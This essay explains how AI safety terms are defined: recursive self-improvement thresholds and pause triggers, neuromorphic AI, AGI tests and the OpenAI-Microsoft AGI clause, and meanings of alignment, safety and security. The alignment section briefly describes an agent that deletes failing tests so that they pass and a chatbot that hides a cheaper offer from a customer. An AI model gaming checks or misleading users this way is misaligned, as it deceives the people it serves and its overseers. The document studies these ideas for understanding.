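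- **Supremacy**: Progress would speed up if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in the computer's way.

Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. She thought AI companies had probably not reached adequacy in research, but she wouldn't be shocked to learn they had. It would be hard to know, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely manage it.

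The loss from removing people does not measure how much the AI contributes. Cotra points out that modern farms would lose well over 90 percent of their yield without machines and 100 percent without people. Similarly, AI could be extremely valuable to a laboratory and still be unable to run it without people.

### Most terms are used once

Cunningham's catalogue lists these definitions alongside older ones. It covers 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to Clark's newsletter, and charts which terms each one uses. Most terms appear only in the publication that coined them, such as "PASTA", a 2021 term for AI that automates the work needed to speed up science and technology. A few caught on, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "explosive growth" and "recursive self-improvement".

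Cunningham chose the publications, so a term that looks abandoned in his chart could be common elsewhere, and terms coined in 2026 had hardly had time to spread. The pattern is still believable, but the terms that did catch on have been given different meanings. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes our old models of the world useless, while the economist William Nordhaus uses it for the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year. The meaning of "ASARA" changed within a year. Daniel Eth and Davidson first used it for AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and then Davidson and Houlden added the two thirties. Writers therefore have to choose between a new term that may be ignored and an old one that readers may take in its earlier sense.

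### Has it begun? One laboratory, several answers

In a hypothetical AI laboratory, AI writes most of the code and chooses some of the experiments, while people set the goals and buy the chips. The staff get twice as much done as they would without AI, and this advantage has grown with each new model they build.

| Definition of RSI, or of a related threshold | Has the laboratory reached it? |
|---|---|
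| AI helps to speed up AI research (Axios) | Yes |
| Compounding speedup of a lab, "prosaic" (Clark) | Yes |
| Strong self-improvement (Yudkowsky) | Partly |
| The system makes all its own modifications (Yampolskiy) | No |
| AI designs its successor fully autonomously (Anthropic) | No |
| 30 AIs at 30 times human speed for every researcher (Davidson and Houlden) | No |
| Adequacy in AI research (Planned Obsolescence) | Unclear |
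| Parity in AI research (Planned Obsolescence) | Almost certainly not |

The laboratory fits one of the stages Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which AI has taken over a significant share of the work but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. That is why the answer is "partly". Yampolskiy classes teams of people and AI as indirect RSI, but he is reluctant to describe them as improving themselves while the human scientists stay the same.

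Adequacy is unclear because we don't know how well the AI would do if it also had to set the goals. It might make slow progress or get stuck within weeks. Parity is easier to judge. Without AI, the laboratory would run at half speed, so parity would require the AI to keep it running at more than half speed without any people. That is unlikely when people set all the goals.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the classic scenario as a feedback loop in software. Such a loop can run on chips that people bought, so who buys the chips matters less for this scenario than for Cotra's production milestones, which the laboratory is far from reaching.

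It also makes the evidence from real laboratories harder to interpret. If a company buys far more chips every year, its models may improve mainly for that reason, so faster progress wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Producing more code doesn't speed up all of a laboratory's work by the same amount, either. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 percent of the time it used to, so the laboratory is only about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude has written more. Prosaic RSI at Anthropic is plausible, but the eightfold increase in code is weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

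### What a warning or a rule has to specify

Journalists gave different definitions even when they were reporting on the same essay. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted the phrase "without human involvement". Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, used "without meaningful human involvement", and Scientific American used "with little human input". A laboratory where a few people approve each new training run would meet Scientific American's definition but not the one in Axios.

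Companies can also seem to disagree when they don't. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of RSI in current systems. The contrast with Anthropic's "not there yet" may only mean that OpenAI was using a looser definition, not that it was ahead. The same article reports that sceptics stress the gap between AI that writes code on request and AI that manages the whole effort. They could accept every figure in Anthropic's essay and still doubt the maximalist version.

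Forecasts have the same weakness. Clark's 60 percent is for an AI that can design its own successor by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit under 30 percent for "full AI R&D automation" by the same date. These may well be different views about the same event, but Cotra says that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a forecast that puts it only a few years away. One definition of full automation she has used allows progress to slow by up to 25 percent when the technical staff leave, a number she admits is arbitrary.

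The definition matters more if a pause depends on it. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development, and says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Suppose governments agreed to pause "when recursive self-improvement begins". By Clark's prosaic definition, there was already a case for pausing in June 2026. By Anthropic's, the pause wouldn't start until an AI could build its successor alone, and by then a pause might be too late to be much use. If the trigger were adequacy, nobody could be sure when it had been reached.

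Other policies call for other thresholds. In August 2026 the think tank IFP published 23 proposals for dealing with increasingly automated AI research, including more transparency. Clark's newsletter presented them as "RSI ideas". A law requiring companies to disclose how far they had automated their research would cover our imaginary laboratory today, but the laboratory would have nothing to report if the law covered only "RSI" in the sense of Anthropic's essay. The broad version is better for disclosure, since the point is to get information before the situation becomes dangerous. A rule that stops development needs a narrower trigger that an inspector can check. Cotra's 25 percent test is precise, but an inspector can't run it unless the whole technical staff stops working.

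## What does neuromorphic AI mean?

"Neuromorphic" means roughly "in the form of nerves". Engineers use the word for electronics that work somewhat like a brain. AI researchers also use it for algorithms borrowed from neuroscience, which may run on ordinary computers. Bostrom uses it for advanced AI that copies some of the brain's methods without reproducing a whole brain. He warns that neuromorphic AI may be especially unsafe, but his warning is about machines that could rival human intelligence, not today's brain-like chips.

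### Chips with neurons

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the word "neuromorphic" in 1989, according to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025). His student Misha Mahowald developed a silicon retina, a chip that imitated some of the eye's processing.

A digital chip treats each transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Mead instead ran transistors at voltages too low to switch them fully on. In this range, current changes exponentially with voltage, much as it does in a nerve cell's membrane. As Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou (2026) recount in *What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?*, Mead thought biology needs 10,000 to a billion times less energy than digital logic because it uses physics like this.

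An ordinary processor fetches data from a separate memory, processes it in step with a clock and sends the result back. Moving the data takes time and energy. A neuromorphic chip keeps data in or next to the circuits that use it, and those circuits can stay idle until a signal arrives. The signals are spikes, brief pulses like the ones nerve cells send. In IBM's *What is neuromorphic computing?*, Caballar and Stryker explain that each artificial neuron gathers charge from incoming spikes and fires a spike if the charge reaches a threshold, and that otherwise the charge leaks away.

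Suppose a neuron's threshold is 10 units, each incoming spike adds 4, and 1 unit leaks away every millisecond. Three spikes a millisecond apart bring the charge to 4, then 7, then 10, and the neuron fires. If the same three spikes come ten milliseconds apart, the charge never gets above 4 and the neuron doesn't fire. A neuron in a conventional network would simply add up its inputs.

Intel's Loihi chips are among the best-known neuromorphic chips, and its Hala Point system combines them to provide more than a billion artificial neurons. IBM has TrueNorth and its successor, NorthPole. Two other large machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, were part of the European Union's Human Brain Project and are now in their second generation.

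### The engineers' own argument

Chakrabartty and his co-authors are engineers in the field, and they think it lacks a proper definition. Classical computing has Boolean logic and quantum computing has its own mathematics, but "brain-inspired" is only a family resemblance. They want to separate neuromorphic "emulation", in which ordinary digital circuits calculate what neurons would do, from "realization", in which the physics of the material does the computing. Most current platforms, including the largest spiking systems, are emulators. (This has nothing to do with whole brain emulation, which comes up below.)

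They propose defining the field by thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. A neuromorphic computer would solve a problem by letting a physical system settle towards a low-energy state, using random noise to help it search. This definition is closer to what Mead had in mind, but it doesn't describe how people use the word now, and it would exclude many of the most famous neuromorphic chips.

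In 2025 the neuroinformatics researcher Giacomo Indiveri raised a similar worry in an editorial called "Neuromorphic is dead. Long live neuromorphic". According to Chakrabartty and colleagues, he complains that people now use the word for things Mead never meant by it. *Neuromorphic to me* (2025), a laboratory blog post prompted by the editorial, says that the word seems to mean something slightly different to everyone. The post's best attempt at a definition is emulating aspects of the brain "more closely than standard digital architectures do". By that definition, being neuromorphic is a matter of degree, so the word is vague as well as ambiguous.

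*The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) describes a workshop debate about whether to judge neuromorphic technology by practical measures, such as size, power and speed, rather than by its faithfulness to biology. The definition of "neuromorphic" matters little to an engineer who cares only about the practical measures.

### Algorithms borrowed from the brain

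The word has also spread from hardware to software. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, define the field as a brain-inspired approach to designing both hardware and algorithms. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) calls the hardware "neuromorphic computing" and the algorithms designed for it "neuromorphic AI".

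Other researchers don't keep to that division. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control* (2026) has the subtitle "Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning in Conventional Computing", yet it describes neuromorphic hardware as "entirely separate" from traditional computer architecture. The two uses are consistent if "neuromorphic" refers to an algorithm in the subtitle and a machine in the description, but readers have to infer this.

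It is also unclear how much an algorithm has to borrow from the brain to count as neuromorphic. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first artificial neurons, inspired by the anatomy of the brain. The networks behind today's chatbots descend from them, so if ancestry were enough, nearly all modern AI would be neuromorphic. People usually require a closer resemblance to biology, such as neurons that communicate in spikes, but they haven't agreed on which features are necessary.

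### Bostrom's meaning

Bostrom's sense of the term depends on whole brain emulation, which is machine intelligence made by copying the computational structure of a particular brain. In his account, a machine would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, software would turn the images into a three-dimensional map of its neurons and connections, and a powerful computer would run the resulting model. If everything worked, this would produce a digital mind with the original person's memories and personality. The method would require good models of the brain's parts, but not a theory of how thinking works.

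This is still a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and building models. But no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of an organism's neurons at once, even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A human has over 80 billion.

For Bostrom, neuromorphic AI mimics some aspects of how the cortex (the brain's outer layer) is organized, but not faithfully enough to count as an emulation. He suggests in a note that the dividing line might be whether the system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or of a generic human. By that test, a simulated generic brain could count as an emulation, but *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) places it somewhere between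 neuromorphic AI and emulation.

This definition doesn't mention spikes or special chips, so an AI that copied the cortex's way of learning would qualify even if it ran in an ordinary data center. The AI Impacts glossary, which follows Bostrom closely, uses "neuromorphic" in the entry for another term but doesn't define it.

### The technology coupling argument

Two technologies are coupled, in Bostrom's sense, if developing one tends to bring about the other. Imagine a funder who thinks emulations would be safer than synthetic AI, which is AI designed without copying the brain. Paying for emulation research looks like the obvious thing to do, but Bostrom argues that it could backfire:

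1. Emulation research would produce detailed maps of brains and better models of cortical networks.
2. Somebody could use these to build neuromorphic AI before anyone finished an emulation.
3. Neuromorphic AI would probably be less safe than an emulation, because it wouldn't have human motives by default.
4. It would probably also be less safe than synthetic AI. Engineers usually have to understand a system to build it from scratch, but they can copy a piece of biology without understanding it.
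5. So the funder, aiming for the best outcome, could get the worst one.

Bostrom calls the strength of the coupling debatable and accepts that some synthetic designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones. In his book, he says only that progress on emulation has "a good chance" of enabling neuromorphic AI first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short article published in The Conversation the same year, he says that emulation efforts "would probably spill over" into neuromorphic AI.

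Emulation has another disadvantage: synthetic AI would eventually be more powerful, so a world that developed emulations first would still have to survive the arrival of synthetic AI. If the chance of catastrophe is p₁ in the first transition and p₂ in the second, the total chance is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on step 2. Suppose the two transitions on the emulation path carry risks of 5 and 10 percent, for a total of 14.5 percent, while the risk is 20 percent if synthetic AI arrives first and 40 percent if neuromorphic AI does. If a push for emulation must end in either emulation or neuromorphic AI, it is safer than synthetic AI only if it has at least a 78 percent chance of reaching emulation first. Someone could therefore think emulation is clearly the safest option and still oppose funding it.

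### Replies from people who like brain research

Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three. He estimates that safety follows a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more similar to the human brain. Safety falls at first, as the AI gets messier and harder to align, and then rises as the copy of the brain becomes good enough to include compassion and other human values.

But Eth thinks a funder can choose technologies that favor emulation over neuromorphic AI. Much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than a cell, so emulation probably needs nanoscale probes that can study living synapses. Neuromorphic AI depends more on a conceptual understanding of the brain. This reply is weakened by his own point that the same probes would greatly help neuroscience in general, since neuroscience is one of the two main things neuromorphic AI needs.

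The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different distinction, between learning and innate drives, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). Connectomics is the mapping of how neurons connect. Byrnes accepts step 2, since he expects that somebody would build brain-like AGI before an emulation was ready. In his theory, though, the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms.

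He thinks wiring maps would help with that. A map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has already learned and reveals little about how it learns. A map is very useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of peculiar circuits that do specific jobs. If researchers worked out those circuits, they might be able to give a brain-like AI humane motives on purpose, which would weaken step 3. He doesn't think this makes brain-like AGI safe. A podcast interview with him is titled *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

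*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a more recent forum essay, is much less hopeful. It argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the emulation problem would be quite bad, because AI companies would use the partial results. It also objects to filling gaps in the brain data with machine learning, because each patch adds something non-human, so the result could be more capable without being any more like a person. If that's right, a project that set out to build an emulation could produce neuromorphic AI and mistakenly call it an emulation. The essay cites Byrnes and tentatively allows that connectomics may be an exception.

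*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explores direct benefits to AI safety. One of its proposals is the embodied digital twin, a simulated animal with a brain and a body. Brain recordings constrain such a model more tightly than behavior alone does, so it might copy the animal's reasons for acting as well as its actions. But according to the paper, the value of this for AI safety depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate.

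Step 4 may be less convincing now than the other steps. Bostrom was comparing neuromorphic AI with synthetic AI that its builders would understand fairly well. Today's leading models are synthetic, but they are produced by training, and nobody fully understands them. They may still be easier to control than a partly copied cortex, but the difference is probably smaller than it seemed in 2014.

Bostrom noted that speeding up emulation could put it ahead of AI only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That no longer seems likely, since synthetic AI is now proving conjectures that were open for decades, while nobody has finished recording a worm's nervous system. The worry in the forum essay still applies, because it is about brain research making mainstream AI more capable, not about a separate kind of AI arriving first.

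### Is neuromorphic AI riskier?

If "neuromorphic" refers to chips, the claim "neuromorphic AI is riskier" compares the same AI on two kinds of hardware. Moving a model to a different chip doesn't give it new goals, so any added risk would have to come from what the hardware makes possible, such as running powerful AI on little energy in a small device that is hard to monitor. Testing this would require measurements of speed and energy use on the same tasks. Caballar and Stryker report that the field lacks established benchmarks and has few real-world applications, so there is little evidence yet.

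A separate concern is that a chip that keeps learning can change after release, so the results of earlier safety tests might no longer apply. The machine that Chakrabartty and colleagues hope for would learn this way, with no separate training phase. Continual learning raises the same concern on any hardware.

If the sentence is about algorithms, it is too broad to test. A spiking network that steers a small drone and a general learning method based on the cortex pose very different dangers. Someone would have to pick one algorithm, compare it with a conventional one for the same job, and find out which is more capable and which is easier to inspect and correct.

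In Bostrom's sense, the sentence is about machines that don't exist, so the relevant evidence is indirect. It concerns whether partial knowledge of the brain is enough to build a powerful AI, how well the builders would understand that AI, and whether they could give it decent motives. Measurements of a Loihi chip don't help answer any of these questions.

### How a reader could mix them up

*Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the technology "the next generation of AI". It first says that researchers want AI that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, which is a claim about hardware. It then describes self-driving cars that stopped for a STOP sign printed on a T-shirt, and suggests that feedback and context would prevent the mistake. This is mostly a claim about algorithms, since a conventional computer can run feedback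 loops too. The article ends by hoping for neuromorphic AI that "behaves much more like the intelligence that's trying to design it", which is close to Bostrom's subject.

Caballar and Stryker go further and say that neuromorphic computing can serve as "one of the building blocks of artificial superintelligence". Someone who knew the word only from Bostrom could read these pages and conclude that IBM and a national laboratory were openly building the kind of AI he most feared, while someone who knew it only from engineering might think Bostrom objected to low-power chips.

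A single machine could also fit more than one sense of the term. Dickman describes plans for a computer with as many neurons as the human cerebral cortex. Calculations suggest it could run at least 250,000 times faster than a biological brain while using 10 kilowatts. These figures describe only the hardware. Whether the computer would also be neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense depends on what its neurons were connected to do.

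## Which other AI safety terms are used loosely?

The terms "AGI", "alignment", "safety" and "security" are hard for people outside the field to avoid because they appear in contracts, laws and company announcements, and newspapers have also used "scheming". Few of these people need to say "seed AI" or "neuromorphic".

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

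### Seventy definitions and a formula

A definition of AGI has to rest on some idea of intelligence. The seventy or so definitions that Shane Legg and his co-author, Marcus Hutter, published in 2007 came from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter condensed what these had in common into one sentence, which says that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turned the sentence into a formula:

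Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum (Σ) covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

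Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would get about 0.119 overall. A second agent that scored 0.5 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one would get about 0.094. The first agent ranks higher, even though the second scored perfectly in the more complex environment.

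The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate it, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which agent scores higher. AGI Society lists a related but more practical measure, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which puts agents into automatically generated environments and allows for different speeds and levels of ability. Neither measure includes a threshold above which a system counts as AGI, so someone would have to choose one.

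### Ten domains, ten points each

The ten-domain test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 does include a line: AGI has to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of testing, and each is worth 10 percent of the total:

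| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a gap the total score doesn't show. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 percent, yet it would be like an employee who forgets each working day by the next morning. It wouldn't be AGI under the definition, because a well-educated adult can remember things.

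Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 percent to about 51. Hendrycks and colleagues do publish the separate scores, so readers can recalculate the total with different weights.

The tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that this definition gives evaluators a repeatable procedure, but notes that repeating a test doesn't show that it is valid for machines. For example, a person with a huge vocabulary has usually read a lot and can discuss what they have read. Psychologists can rely on links like that because they have checked them in many people, but nobody has checked them in each new kind of AI.

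### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists questions this leaves open, including which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed and how much the work can cost. The definition also mixes a claim about ability with a claim about markets. A system might replace workers because it is cheap, without matching how they think, and some mental abilities have no market.

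The definition of AGI has practical consequences because it was written into a contract. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the two companies' 36-page agreement from 2019 uses almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explains that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover the resulting system. The six directors could therefore withhold OpenAI's most valuable product from Microsoft by deciding that a vague definition had been met.

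A 2023 agreement introduced the $100 billion profit test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites the news site The Information's finding that the test was added to the economic definition and didn't replace it, so a narrow product couldn't have qualified on sales alone. The figure was the maximum return due to early investors, not a measure of intelligence.

The next change was to who decides. OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's verdict:

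- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its position as the only cloud provider selling direct access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. The companies needed a rule they could apply immediately, so they based it on computing power, which engineers can measure.

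OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27 that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved, had not changed. New terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, without mentioning AGI, removed most of what depended on that definition and process. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

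The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets the phrase about technology progress as an apparent reference to the AGI clause. Willison (2026) concludes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause is dead. That is probably right about its main commercial effects. But the April announcement doesn't explain what happened to the expert panel or Microsoft's research rights, so part of the clause may survive in the unpublished contract.

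OpenAI's other promises still use the term "AGI". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let the company become a public benefit corporation. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. If a dangerous model clearly fell short of AGI, a director might argue that the mission barely applied to it. That would be a strained reading, but a definition of AGI in the agreement could rule it out.

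### A rule for settling AGI claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to judge definitions instead of adding another. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could independent evaluators run a test and agree on the result?
2. Does the definition require breadth, across domains fixed in advance or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
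3. Does it state whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
5. Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that nobody can change the tasks after seeing the results?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine all this into one number. Under the resulting rule, nobody can settle an AGI claim publicly until its definition, comparison group, tasks and certifier are fixed.

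The paper applies this to a claim typical of 2023 to 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What counts as AGI | Did the systems of 2024–25 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Doing most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Reaching "Competent" on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels | No, they were "Emerging" |
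| Matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains | No |
| Learning unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as people | No |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single meaning worth settling on, doesn't determine whether the claim is true. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the comparison with a well-educated adult from Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement that the AI match that adult in every domain.

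The last row quickly became dated. It relies on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private set. AGI Society reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version in which the AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal by itself. The model scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

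*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not settle the dispute by itself. That's true while AI systems meet some definitions of AGI but not others, a period that could be short or could last decades. If a system met every definition in the table, the choice of definition would no longer matter much.

Even a fixed definition has to specify what is being tested. Astra's two ARC scores come from one model in two setups. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's systems.

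The paper's ratings deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring, and no one else has tested whether the questions produce the same answers. Aguilera Briones also assembled the worst-rated definition, beating people at a chosen set of tasks, from common arguments rather than taking it from an advocate, who might have worded it better. The point about fixing the definition first doesn't depend on the ratings.

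### Who gains from the vagueness?

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the lack of a shared definition of AGI benefits some of the people who use the term. Whoever defines it decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect investment, regulation and contracts. A company may also use the vagueness to make AGI seem close when it is raising money and distant when it is talking to regulators.

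The Microsoft clause supports part of this argument. In 2019 OpenAI had a loose definition and the sole right to apply it, which must have been useful in negotiations. But the companies spent seven years removing that looseness, first with a sum of money, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* suggests that OpenAI valued the freedom to get computing power from Microsoft's competitors more than "whatever AGI meant". Neither company seems to have wanted to rely on the word for long when billions of dollars depended on it.

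Precise definitions can also serve someone's interests. The $100 billion threshold was much clearer than the charter's definition, and it protected investors. OpenAI's power in 2019 came mainly from being both a party to the contract and the judge of whether AGI had arrived. An independent judge would have removed most of that power even if the definition had stayed vague, while an exact definition would have left some of it in place if OpenAI had remained the judge.

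Commercial interest also can't explain why "AGI" is vague in the first place. The term was vague when it was only a book title, and academics with nothing to sell still disagree about it. Commercial interest may help explain why business leaders leave it vague. Huang sells the chips that AI companies run on, and a definition would have given critics something to check. But this benefit isn't evidence of a motive, and the paper warns against that inference. Aguilera Briones also discloses that the framework's adoption would help the author's own career.

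The paper acknowledges that researchers can study how to oversee an AI, or whether it deceives people, without deciding whether it is AGI.

### Aligned with whom?

"Alignment" can mean that a model does what its user asks, that it acts on values society broadly shares, or that it pursues the aims its developer intended. A model that helps a user commit a burglary is aligned in the first sense but not the second.

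A bank might train a chatbot to recommend its own mortgages. A customer asks for the cheapest mortgage on the market. The chatbot has a cheaper offer from another bank in its data, but it recommends its own bank's mortgage and doesn't mention the other. This is what the bank intended, but the chatbot has failed its user, and most people would probably think it has broken a shared rule against misleading customers about money. If it had named the cheaper offer, it would have served the customer well, but the bank's engineers might have reported an alignment problem.

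What people say can also differ from what they mean. If a programmer tells an AI agent to make every test pass and it deletes the tests that fail, it has followed the instruction but done something the programmer never wanted. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by defining an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name is incompetent but not misaligned. This distinction helps diagnose failures, but two agents could do the same damage and only one of them be misaligned, depending on what each was trying to do, which we can't observe directly.

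*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses the heading "alignment with human values" but explains it as making an AI's goals match human intentions. Values and intentions differ whenever somebody intends harm. For example, the paper lists content filters as one method of alignment. A filter that blocks instructions for making a poison brings a model closer to society's values but further from the intentions of a user who asks for them. The paper also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The raters usually follow the developer's guidelines, so the result may reflect the developer's intentions more than "human values" suggests.

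People hold conflicting values, so "society's values" isn't a single target either. A chatbot that explains the law on assisted dying to a terminally ill person will please some people and appall others. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because people disagree deeply about morality, designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair. Whether a model meets that standard is much harder to test than whether it follows instructions.

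Which sense of "alignment" matters depends on the danger. Suppose a company announces that it has solved alignment, meaning that its model always obeys the user. Someone worried about criminals should be alarmed, because the model would obey criminals too. Someone worried about AI taking over should be relieved, because they fear a model that follows nobody's intentions.

### Safety, security and the hijacked car

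People often treat "AI safety" and "AI security" as the same thing, or use "safety" for both. Lin and colleagues give the example of the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. They propose separating the terms by intent. AI safety would be a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security would be its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Systems engineers have an older idea of safety that doesn't fit either definition neatly.

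Their example comes from computer networks. When Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line may alter it. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob can repeat the calculation. If the numbers differ, Bob knows the transmission was corrupted. But a checksum won't reveal the change if Eve alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for the altered message. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares only with Bob to protect against this.

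The same difference affects how people estimate risk. Suppose a self-driving car misreads one stop sign in a million because of a rare pattern of light. We would expect about ten mistakes over ten million stop signs, and we could debate whether that is acceptable. But if an attacker learns to reproduce the pattern, they could make it appear at any junction they choose, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer measures the risk.

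A system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues mention a car that drives safely in normal conditions but is open to remote hacking, and a medical AI that keeps its data secure but gives biased results. When an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, they treat the hijacking as a security failure that causes a safety failure.

That is a sensible description, but it doesn't quite follow from their definition. If the attacker wanted the crash, the harm was intended, so it shouldn't count as a safety failure. We could say the carmaker didn't intend the harm, but then nearly every successful attack would also be a safety failure. The definition needs to specify whose intentions matter.

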